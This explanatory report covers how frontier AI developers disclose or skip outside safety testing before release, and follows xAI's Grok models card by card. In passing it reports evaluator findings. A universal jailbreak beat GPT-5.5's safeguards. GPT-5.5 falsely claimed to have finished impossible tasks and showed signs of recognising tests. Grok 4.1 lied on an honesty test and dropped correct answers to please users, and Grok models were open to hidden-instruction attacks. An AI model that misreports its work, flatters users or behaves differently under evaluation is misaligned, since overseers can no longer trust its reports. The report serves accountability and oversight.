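# Frontier AI developers that minimize or decline external testing before release

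## What is external pre-deployment testing, and what counts as declining it?

External pre-deployment testing is safety testing of an AI model by people outside the company that developed it, before the public can use the model. These outsiders, or third-party evaluators, include nonprofits, security firms and government institutes. They test for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour such as deception, as many frontier developers also do themselves before release. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their models can write software and plan experiments, and the same skills could help someone break into a network or make a pathogen more dangerous.

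The argument for using outside testers is that developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. They choose the tests and decide which results to publish. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies on safety, developers have a reason to pick lenient tests or play down alarming results, because such results can delay a release.

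The public mostly learns about external tests from the model card, also called a system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. Some developers name their outside evaluators and summarise the findings. Others mention none, which may mean that no outsider tested the model or only that the developer published nothing about it. Most of the available evidence concerns what developers disclose, which can differ from what they do.

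### How an outside test runs

External testing starts with a contract, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. Evaluators sign non-disclosure terms but may use their results for non-commercial research and academic publication if OpenAI has approved the text in writing. The agreements treat unreleased models, all their outputs, the evaluator's own work product and the contract's terms as confidential. OpenAI offers all its evaluators compensation, as direct payment or subsidised use of its models, though some decline it. The company says payment never depends on the results.

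Next the developer gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. The evaluator normally queries it remotely while the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. Some tests are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Others give the model tools and a long task, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Specialists may also spend hours in open-ended conversation with the model to find the limits of what it will do.

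Test results depend a good deal on the setup. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites simulated network attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body. Raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest budget. Such a result establishes only a minimum for the model's capability.

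The evaluator then reports to the developer, which usually puts a summary in the model card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, which surveys the companies it grades, that OpenAI lets evaluators fact-check these summaries before release but has the final say over what goes into the card.

Reviewing a developer's own tests is similar to external testing but does not count as it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with open weights (parameters that anyone can download and alter), it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Few organisations outside the large labs could test this, so OpenAI ran the experiment itself and asked outsiders to review the method and results. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to their comments, but the reviewers ran no tests of their own.

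### What each level of access lets a tester see

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The evaluator sees what a customer would see when using a public-style interface. If the model refuses, the evaluator can't tell whether a filter or the model's training caused the refusal, or whether the model could have answered correctly. This access is suitable for testing the finished product's protections.

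In testing with the filters off, the developer disables the separate programs that screen prompts and answers. The evaluator sees the model's own behaviour, including its trained refusals, which can still hide its knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had this kind of access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a high refusal rate limited what SecureBio could learn from one of its sets of laboratory-style tasks.

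A helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or filters, avoids that problem. It shows what the model could do for someone who had defeated every safeguard. It can't be used to test how hard the safeguards are to defeat, so an evaluator who wants to test both capabilities and safeguards also needs a version with the safeguards in place.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class all of this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only the model's output. That output sometimes includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, which helps an evaluator tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from inability. Grey-box access also opens part of the model's internals, for example by showing the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token or by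 allowing evaluators to train it further on their own data. White-box access opens all the internals, including the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs), and lets evaluators change them. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on the internals uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed. They also warn that deeper access carries greater security risks.

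In practice, developers give evaluators much less access than that. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute how much access they had given evaluators, and none reported providing more than a helpful-only model.

### GPT-5.5: extensive testing, and what it missed

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after five named organisations had tested it. Two are government bodies: UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The details below come from OpenAI.

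| Evaluator | Subject | Version and access | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, nonprofit | Biology | Two pre-release checkpoints, content filters off | The later checkpoint beat all expert human scores on knowledge tests |
| CAISI, US government | Biology, cyberattack | Checkpoint representative of the launch version, plus one with reduced refusals | No broad rise in biological capabilities relevant to national security over a helpful-only GPT-5 |
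| Irregular, security firm | Cyberattack | Not described | Solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios; GPT-5.4 solved 5 |
| UK AISI, UK government | Cyberattack, safeguards | Checkpoint representative of the launch version, plus one with reduced refusals | Completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 1 of 10 attempts |
| Apollo Research, specialist in AI deception | Deception, sabotage | Checkpoint representative of the final model | Falsely reported finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples; GPT-5.4 did so in 7% |

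A sixth organisation, METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, had early access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because METR was short of capacity and had a longer project with OpenAI under way. So a well-known evaluator may be missing from a model card even though the developer offered it access.

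According to the same survey answers, evaluators can test the public version of a model and publish their findings without asking OpenAI, but they need its approval to publish anything they learned before release. Some findings are never published, which OpenAI says can be the evaluator's preference, as with some of the testing by CAISI and UK AISI. UK AISI published an account of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to on 30 April, a week after the model's release. The Decoder reports that Irregular had helped build UK AISI's advanced tasks, so the two organizations' cyber results are slightly less independent of each other than they appear.

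This is a lot of testing by the industry's standards, but it did not establish whether GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked. UK AISI also attacked the safeguards that are supposed to stop the model from helping criminals. Within six hours, its experts had built a universal jailbreak, a single method that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI to check had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model even though the institute could not confirm that the changes worked.

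OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its separate campaigns with outside attackers. That is real evidence, but it concerns attacks OpenAI already knew about and doesn't show how well the final safeguards would have withstood another six hours of testing by the UK team. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on. He accepted that the new safeguards might well be robust, but objected that testing is of limited use when evaluators cannot check the final product and the company is free to ignore them.

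The testing also had smaller gaps. SecureBio tested checkpoints that differed slightly from the model OpenAI deployed, and it did not systematically test for jailbreaks. Apollo found almost no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), but in 52% of the samples from one sandbagging test, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment evaluation. OpenAI accepts that this complicates the result. The term "pre-deployment" can also mislead, because OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the outside tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

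As far as the public record shows, no outsider checked OpenAI's own tests either. The Institute looked for independent reviews of internal safety evaluations at all nine companies and found no mention of one for any current flagship model. Such a review would be closer to an audit than model testing is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a much broader examination than model testing, one that covers a whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, with access to non-public records.

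### Private tests, government tests and benchmarks

In a privately commissioned test, the developer chooses the evaluator and often pays it. OpenAI listed only CAISI, UK AISI and METR as free of financial ties to the company, not Irregular, Apollo or SecureBio. Payment does not make a finding wrong, but an evaluator that depends on developers for access and income risks losing them by being difficult.

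Government institutes don't have that commercial dependence, and they can draw on expertise that private firms lack. For GPT-5.5, CAISI worked with other parts of the US government on scenarios relevant to national security. However, the public may see less of the results when governments do the testing.

Whether a test counts as safety testing depends on its purpose, regardless of who runs it. A software company with early access might run a capability benchmark, such as measuring how many programming tasks a new model completes, to help its customers decide whether to buy the model. This is not safety testing. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave OpenAI feedback on GPT-5.5 before release, and nothing in OpenAI's description makes that a safety test. Irregular is also a private firm, and its set of attack scenarios is a benchmark, but the benchmark counts as safety testing because it measures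 whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

### Five states of disclosure

On the public record, a release can be in one of five states.

| State | What the developer has made public |
|---|---|
| Named testers with findings | Who tested the model, and at least a summary of what they found |
| Named testers without findings | Who tested the model, but no results |
| Unnamed testers | That outsiders tested the model, but not who they were |
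| Silence | Nothing about outside safety testing, one way or the other |
| Stated absence | That the developer commissioned no outside safety test |

When a release involves several tests, the best-documented one determines the release's state. GPT-5.5 therefore belongs in the top row, even though OpenAI's card does not name the outside attackers in its cyber campaigns.

Only an explicit statement that no outside testing took place is direct evidence that a developer declined it. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, gave an answer of this kind to the Future of Life Institute. It answered "no" when asked whether it had commissioned organisations with no financial or governance ties to it to test for the dangerous capabilities it prioritised. Even this answer does not rule out a test by a firm with such ties, or one that a government ran on its own initiative. OpenAI answered "yes"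 to the same question but included evaluators that it did not list as free of financial ties, so at least one company read the wording loosely. Z.ai's survey form also lists an older model, GLM-4.6, while the Institute applies the answer to GLM-5.

A lack of public mention is weaker evidence that no external testing took place. The Institute's entry for several companies is "No public mention", and it had little other information because four of the nine companies did not return its survey. A test can easily go unreported. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Under terms like OpenAI's, an evaluator could not reveal the contract's terms or its results without permission. Government findings may also stay internal, and a developer may leave a tester out of the card. OpenAI told the Institute that Gray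 Swan and FAR.AI had done jailbreak testing for it, but neither name appears in the GPT-5.5 card.

A developer with a reassuring result from a respected outside tester has good reason to publish it, so the longer a company goes without mentioning one, the less likely it is to have one. This inference is only probabilistic, and a single undisclosed contract could overturn it for any given release. Even when a company does disclose external testing, public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Staying silent is also becoming harder in some places. California now requires large frontier developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved when they deploy a new model.

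## Which frontier developers give outsiders little or no access before release?

In mid-2026, five of nine leading AI developers had no outside safety test on the public record for their flagship model. Z.ai reported that it had commissioned none, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had not disclosed whether they had commissioned any. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all named outside testers.

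The table shows what each developer had disclosed at two dates. It draws on two editions of the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in winter 2025 and July 2026. Each edition covers one flagship model per company.

| Developer | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 (evidence to 3 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: named testers with findings (UK AISI, Apollo Research) | Claude Opus 4.7: named testers with findings (UK AISI) |
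| OpenAI | GPT-5: named testers with findings (nine organisations, including METR and CAISI) | GPT-5.5: named testers with findings (five organisations) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: unnamed testers | Gemini 3.1 Pro: named testers with findings (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) |
| Meta | Llama 4: silence | Muse Spark: named testers with findings (eight organisations, including Apollo Research and Irregular) |
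| xAI | Grok 4: unnamed testers | Grok 4.1: silence |
| DeepSeek | R1: silence | V4: silence |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: named tester without findings (a Chinese state academy) | GLM-5: stated absence |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: silence | Qwen 3.5 Max: silence |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Mistral Large 3: silence |

Google DeepMind barely reaches the top state. In 2025 it disclosed that civil society groups and companies had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it named none of them, and its own staff rated the severity of the testers' findings and wrote the reports. In 2026 it named three testers in its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey. It publishes only high-level summaries of outside findings and has the final say over them.

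The top state also covers very different amounts of testing. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic named only UK AISI, which tested the model's hacking ability and looked for signs of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what its developer intends). UK AISI had access to the model's full chain of thought. One of the Institute's expert graders wrote that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint", even though Anthropic came first overall.

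### How the index gathers its evidence

The Institute chose the companies mainly by their April 2026 position on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It kept DeepSeek although that company had no model in the top ten. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is not among the nine companies.

Staff then searched model cards, research papers, company policies and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, part of which covered external testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

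The four companies that didn't answer the survey are the same four that were silent in mid-2026. The survey is one of the places where a company can disclose a test, so a company that skips it is more likely to be silent whatever it does in private. The two facts are therefore not separate signs that these companies do no outside testing. A company with outside testers could have said so in a short answer, which is some reason to doubt that these four had any. But a company may also skip the survey because it has no interest in helping the Institute grade it.

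The two apparent declines in the table also come from the survey. In 2025 xAI told the Institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4, and Z.ai reported working with a state academy on "general safety issues". The Institute cites no published document for either claim. In 2026 xAI skipped the survey for the first time since the first edition, and Z.ai answered "no" to a question about independent testers. Judged on published documents alone, both companies would probably have counted as silent at both dates. The table is therefore poor evidence that either company cut back on testing.

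The evidence for Meta's improvement is stronger because, besides answering the survey, Meta summarised Apollo Research's findings in its published report on Muse Spark.

The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. The models in the mid-2026 column also differ in age. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 dates from November 2025, while Anthropic and OpenAI had announced newer models by the end of June 2026. Each cell describes one model, and the developer may have done more or less for the next one.

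The July report also has some editing errors. One survey answer in OpenAI's column is about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the results table and a C+ in the text. Neither error changes a cell in the comparison, but they are a reason to check individual entries against the companies' own documents.

### What the grades measure

A panel of seven experts graded the companies on this evidence. Anthropic scored 2.66 overall out of 4.3, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87. The panel gave failing grades to xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

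External testing is one of six indicators behind the grade for risk assessment. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, so the grade does not measure external testing alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four companies an F. Neither xAI nor Z.ai had an outside test on record for its current model, but xAI scored higher, probably because it had published some of its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

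The overall grades also depend partly on the Institute's own priorities. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely. A reader who rejects that statement could reasonably discount some of the grades and still accept the record of which companies named testers.

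### Mistral

Mistral, a French company, finished last in the index. The Institute remarks on this because the European Union leads in AI regulation. Mistral was new to the index in 2026, so the table has no earlier entry for it.

The Institute found no public mention of outside testing for Mistral Large 3, and little evidence of internal testing. Mistral's entry is "Not Mentioned" for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research, deception and manipulation. The Institute also found no public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The same information is missing for DeepSeek and Alibaba, but Chinese developers also face a state review before release.

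xAI published Grok 4.1's scores on tests of biological, chemical and hacking knowledge, so outsiders can compare them with later results. The Institute found no comparable scores for Mistral Large 3. Mistral may have run such tests and kept the results private, or it may have run none.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is openly sceptical of the risks most of these tests cover. In remarks the Institute collected from press interviews, he called warnings about extreme AI risks "distraction tactics". He argued that some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He also said there was little scientific evidence for existential risk from AI, or for the claim that language models can generate bioweapons.

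If Mensch is right about bioweapons, paying biologists to test for them would waste money. His argument is a weaker reason to skip other tests. A model that helps criminals break into company networks, or whose safeguards are easy to get around, does harm without threatening human survival.

Mensch does consider one risk serious: that AI will influence how people think and vote. Outsiders can test for that as well. Google DeepMind had third-party evaluators examine a Gemini 3 model for radicalisation, extremism and harms to democracy. The Institute found no mention of any internal or external manipulation test for Mistral Large 3. Mensch didn't mention external testing in these remarks, so any link between his views and the company's silence is an inference.

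Mistral has nevertheless signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A developer can skip this if the model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already passed assessment, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. One of these exceptions might cover Mistral Large 3, but the Institute's entry for the model doesn't mention either.

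Whether a developer signed the code has not reliably predicted whether it names its outside testers. xAI signed the safety and security chapter, which contains the promise about evaluators, but said nothing about outside testing of Grok 4.1. Meta refused to sign the code but named eight outside organisations.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary pledges that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Seven of the nine developers signed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and Mistral. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

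The commitments do not require outside tests. Signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models before release and to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent evaluators or their home governments. They also agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risk. A company could keep these promises without using any outside testers, as long as it disclosed this. Z.ai's "no" in the survey comes closer to such disclosure than the silence of xAI or Mistral.

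Mistral and Z.ai made a firmer promise to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Such a framework sets out which risks the company measures and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither company had published one by June 2026, while the other five signatories had.

By mid-2026, three of the seven signatories had not named any outside testers. Meta had signed almost a year before it released Llama 4, yet the Institute found no mention of outside testing for that model.

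### Agreements with the US government

An agreement with CAISI is more concrete than the Seoul commitments because it gives a specific evaluator a way to access unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have had such agreements since August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

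On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for government evaluation of models before and after release, and for research on AI capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

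An agreement allows CAISI to test models, but it doesn't show that CAISI tested a particular one. Anthropic's agreement was almost two years old when the Institute examined Claude Opus 4.7, and the only outside tester it listed for that model was UK AISI. CAISI may have tested the model and kept the results internal. xAI signed its agreement nearly six months after Grok 4.1 came out, so the agreement couldn't have led to a test before that release, though it could affect later Grok models.

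In June 2026 Meta was in the opposite position, with named private testers but no agreement with CAISI. Kuo (2026), in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*, described Meta as the only major US developer without one and called its talks with the Commerce Department tense. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) that the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review. The title of an article by Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggests that a deal was close. It is unclear whether Meta has signed since.

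The episode also suggests that participation is not fully voluntary for a large US company. The US government has less leverage over DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral. All five developers with announced agreements are US companies or, in Google DeepMind's case, part of one.

Government testing expanded again in August 2026, when the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. Weeks earlier, rogue AI agents had breached companies, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the framework was not released at the time, so the public could not check what the White House had asked of developers or whether that included testing before release.

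## What outside testing has xAI's Grok had, release by release?

xAI reported outside safety testing for three of the six Grok models in the table below. It named none of the testers behind those three claims. For two of the models it summarised the findings in a single sentence, and for the third it gave no findings at all.

| Model | Public from | Model card | What xAI reported about outside safety testing |
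|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Unnamed testers found its hacking ability below a human professional's |
| Grok 4.1 | By 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | Nothing |
| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Unnamed testers examined refusals and scheming; no findings |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 or 9 July 2026 | 14 July 2026, revised 20 July | Nothing |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | Unnamed testers "corroborated" xAI's hacking results; Scale AI supplied one refusal score |
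| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Unclear whether one exists | Record scores on two safety benchmarks, one of them xAI's own |

The table leaves out Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.3. Grok 4 Fast is a cheaper model, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes the company's own tests of it before release. Grok 4.3 appears in later cards as a comparison. xAI has traded as SpaceXAI since July 2026, so its cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 use that name.

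### Grok 4 and the missing card

Elon Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July 2025 (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). xAI published no model card with it. On 17 July, Fortune published *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), which noted the missing model card and the safety commitments xAI had signed in Seoul. xAI did not reply to Fortune's questions.

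Safety researchers at competing companies objected too. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless". He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases but at least did something to assess safety before deployment and documented their findings, while xAI did not. Boaz Barak, who was working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

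Marks worked for a competitor and Hendrycks advised xAI, so neither was neutral. Hendrycks answered the charge that xAI had done no testing but didn't address the charge that it had documented none. In July 2025 nobody outside the company could check who was right about the testing, because xAI had published no results.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, gives Hendrycks some support. It contains results for biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion, which xAI measured with the model's safeguards removed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses, the version of Grok 4 that xAI sells to software developers scored 60%. Human experts scored 22%. But xAI gave no dates for these tests, and the results describe the versions available to customers in August. The card therefore doesn't settle whether xAI had tested Grok 4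 before releasing it six weeks earlier.

xAI mentioned outside testing in only one sentence of the card, reporting that third-party testing had found Grok 4 less able than a human professional to carry out a complete cyberattack. It did not identify the tester, the test or the version tested, or say whether the testing took place before release. xAI gave more detail about its own hacking test, in which Grok 4 solved 43% of the challenges in CyBench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises. xAI ran CyBench using Inspect, free software from UK AISI that anyone can use, so this does not indicate that UK AISI tested the model.

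The outside result matters because xAI drew on the same conclusion when it chose Grok 4's safeguards. It added filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. For hacking, it judged the model's basic refusal policy sufficient, reasoning that current models were still much weaker than human professionals at carrying out complete attacks. Readers need the outside test, or at least a description of it, to judge whether that decision was sensible.

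Oddly, the only outside test reported in the card concerns hacking, even though xAI described biology as the area of highest concern for Grok 4.

### What xAI told the Future of Life Institute

xAI gave more detail when it answered the Future of Life Institute's 2025 surveys. It told the Institute that it had commissioned outside safety testing and had given the testers a helpful-only model for more than five weeks. It did not name them.

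On paper, these terms are more generous than OpenAI's. SecureBio, for example, had to test GPT-5.5 with its trained refusals in place. Testers with five weeks and a model that refuses nothing could learn a lot about Grok 4's knowledge.

None of this can be checked, because xAI withheld the testers' names. If they were named, a journalist could ask them whether they had the access xAI described, and they could object if it had misreported their findings. xAI has not said why it withheld the names. It may have had a good reason, since some evaluators might not want to be publicly associated with Grok, and a government body might want its work kept confidential. These survey answers are the most detailed account of outside access to Grok that xAI has provided. It did not answer the Institute's 2026 survey.

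### Grok 4.1

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, mentions no outside tester. xAI wrote that its safety testing before release was "largely similar" to the testing it had described for Grok 4. Read generously, the phrase could include another outside hacking test. It more likely refers to the internal tests that fill the rest of the card.

The Institute relied on xAI's survey answers as evidence that outsiders had tested Grok 4, but the sentence about hacking in the Grok 4 card would have been enough to count as "unnamed testers". The drop between the two models therefore also appears in xAI's published documents and is not simply a result of xAI skipping the 2026 survey. It may still reflect a change in what xAI reported rather than in what it did.

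In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI also admitted a mistake that an outsider might have caught. xAI had reported in the Grok 4 card that the model answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, which it had translated into six languages. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier tests had used only the English prompts. In all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the requests, depending on the version. xAI warned that the old and new figures are not directly comparable, so the extra languages may account for some or all of the difference.

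xAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but the faulty Grok 4 figures had been public for about three months. An outside tester who tried a few hundred harmful requests in Spanish or Chinese might have noticed the problem much sooner. The card includes other unflattering results as well. Grok 4.1 abandoned correct answers to please the user more often than Grok 4 had, and in its reasoning version it lied in 49% of cases on an honesty test, up from 43%. So xAI does not publish only the internal results that make its models look good, which makes the absence of outside results harder to explain as simple image management.

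### The safety framework

On 31 December 2025, xAI issued a new safety framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*. It lists third-party review, public transparency and information security among the company's ways of addressing the operational and societal risks of advanced AI. This wording supports outside review but does not commit xAI to a particular tester, test or date.

xAI has published cards for Grok 4.20, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 since then. It reported outside safety testing in the first and third and none in the second. Either xAI applies third-party review to some models and not others, or it does not always report it.

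### Grok 4.20

Grok 4.20 was already available in xAI's web and mobile apps when the company published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* on 7 April 2026. The card describes more outside work than any other Grok card. xAI gave third-party evaluators an early version of the model to look for gaps in its refusals across a range of subjects, focusing on catastrophic risk. Evaluators also used an early version to audit the model for deception and scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate.

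Testing an early version gives a developer time to act on what testers find, but xAI did not name the evaluators, say how long they had, or report any of their findings. Every result in the card comes from xAI's own tests, most of them on the final version. A reader can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing worrying, found problems that xAI then fixed, or found problems that it left in place.

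Their findings on refusals would have been especially useful because some of xAI's own figures got worse. The table compares the results in three cards on two public benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how often a model with tools carries out malicious tasks, such as fraud. AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can take control of the model by hiding instructions in the material it reads.

| Model | Malicious tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | Successful hidden-instruction attacks (AgentDojo) |
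|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 14% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning version | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20, single-agent mode | 30% | 33% |

The Grok 4.20 card gives these two scores without the earlier ones, and in it xAI wrote that its safety training greatly improved the model's robustness to attack. The test set-ups may have differed. Grok 4's scores, for instance, depended partly on standing instructions that warned the model about such attacks. The jump from 5% to 33% still needs an explanation, and the evaluators who tested an early version might have been able to provide one.

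xAI did point out a related weakness. It ran an automated audit with a tool based on Petri 2.0, which Anthropic researchers developed. When standing instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it in 32% of cases, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributed this to the new model being better at following such instructions. Using a competitor's published tool makes a test easier for others to repeat, but xAI still chose the scenarios and reported the results.

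The 2026 AI Safety Index missed all of this because it graded Grok 4.1, even though the Institute collected evidence until 3 June, eight weeks after the Grok 4.20 card came out. If it had graded Grok 4.20, xAI's entry would have been "unnamed testers" instead of "silence". That would have been more accurate, but xAI would still have been well behind the four developers that named their testers.

### Grok 4.5

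Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that xAI was launching Grok 4.5. According to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), Musk gave the public release date as 9 July, which probably explains why sources differ on the date. The trade publication Forkast criticised xAI for releasing the model without a model card or safety benchmarks.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed on 14 July, with a revision on 20 July. Neither version mentions an outside safety tester, although xAI had signed its testing agreement with CAISI two months before the release. Outside companies did supply several of the coding and office-work scores.

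The two versions of the card differ in ways that make xAI's own tests harder to interpret. One difference is in the results for CyberGym, a test in which the model tries to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The first version ranked Grok 4.5 first with 80.4% and gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% because Opus had refused every task. In the revised version, xAI made the comparison fairer by using figures that other developers had measured without safeguards. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1%, and two models missing from the first version scored above Grok 4.5.

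A more troubling change, in the biology section, concerns whether the model's safeguards were on during testing. Both versions report that Grok 4.5 answered 90.9% of questions correctly on a test of biological knowledge that could help with weapons, and 87.3% on the chemistry equivalent. xAI stated in the first version that it had run these tests with the model's normal safeguards on, but in the revised version that the safeguards were off unless otherwise noted. This matters because safeguards can block answers and make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. The revised description may well be correct, but readers have to guess because the revised card has no list of changes.

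The revision also seems to have introduced an error. It changed Grok 4.5's reported score on a search test from 85.3% to 38.4%, which is also the model's score on an unrelated database test in the same card. The later card for Grok 4.6 gives 85.3% again. Any company can make mistakes like these in a long document, but xAI's card is the only published account of Grok 4.5's safety testing before release, so readers can't compare it with an outside tester's report.

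### Grok 4.6 and its anonymous corroborators

xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, the date of SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) carries the same date. A day later, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported that this model too had come without a card. xAI may have posted the card some hours after the release, or Forkast may have overlooked it.

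xAI wrote in the card's section on hacking that outside evaluators had received a version of Grok 4.6 without its usual restrictions and had "corroborated" the company's own findings. This is a stronger statement than anything in the Grok 4.20 card because it reports an outcome, but it leaves many questions unanswered.

xAI doesn't say what it means by "corroborated". The evaluators may have repeated xAI's tests and got similar scores, which would show that xAI had run them properly, but their results would share any weakness in the tests. Or they may have run different tests and come to a similar view of the model, which would be better evidence. xAI also gives no outside scores and doesn't say whether the evaluators finished before 12 August.

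The most important claim for the evaluators to check was xAI's judgement that the new model had improved mainly at defending systems, not at carrying out complete attacks. xAI's figures are mixed. On an internal test of finding and fixing security flaws, the score rose from 49.4% for Grok 4.5 to 58.7%. The CyberGym score barely changed, from 79.0% to 79.7%. On CVE-Bench, where the model attacks websites with real vulnerabilities in a sealed environment, the score rose from 35.2% to 39.8%, and on a quiz about knowledge useful for hacking, it rose from 83.2% to 90.1%. An outside opinion on how to interpret these numbers would be valuable, but the word "corroborated" does not show whether the evaluators offered one.

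The statement also covers only what the model can do with its restrictions off, so it gives no outside support for xAI's claim that Grok 4.6, with its safeguards on, complied with just 6.9% of hacking requests that could serve harmful ends. That figure comes from HackerBench, an internal test. Five days after release, xAI corrected its HackerBench, self-harm and honesty results. The Grok 4.6 card lists these corrections, unlike the revised Grok 4.5 card.

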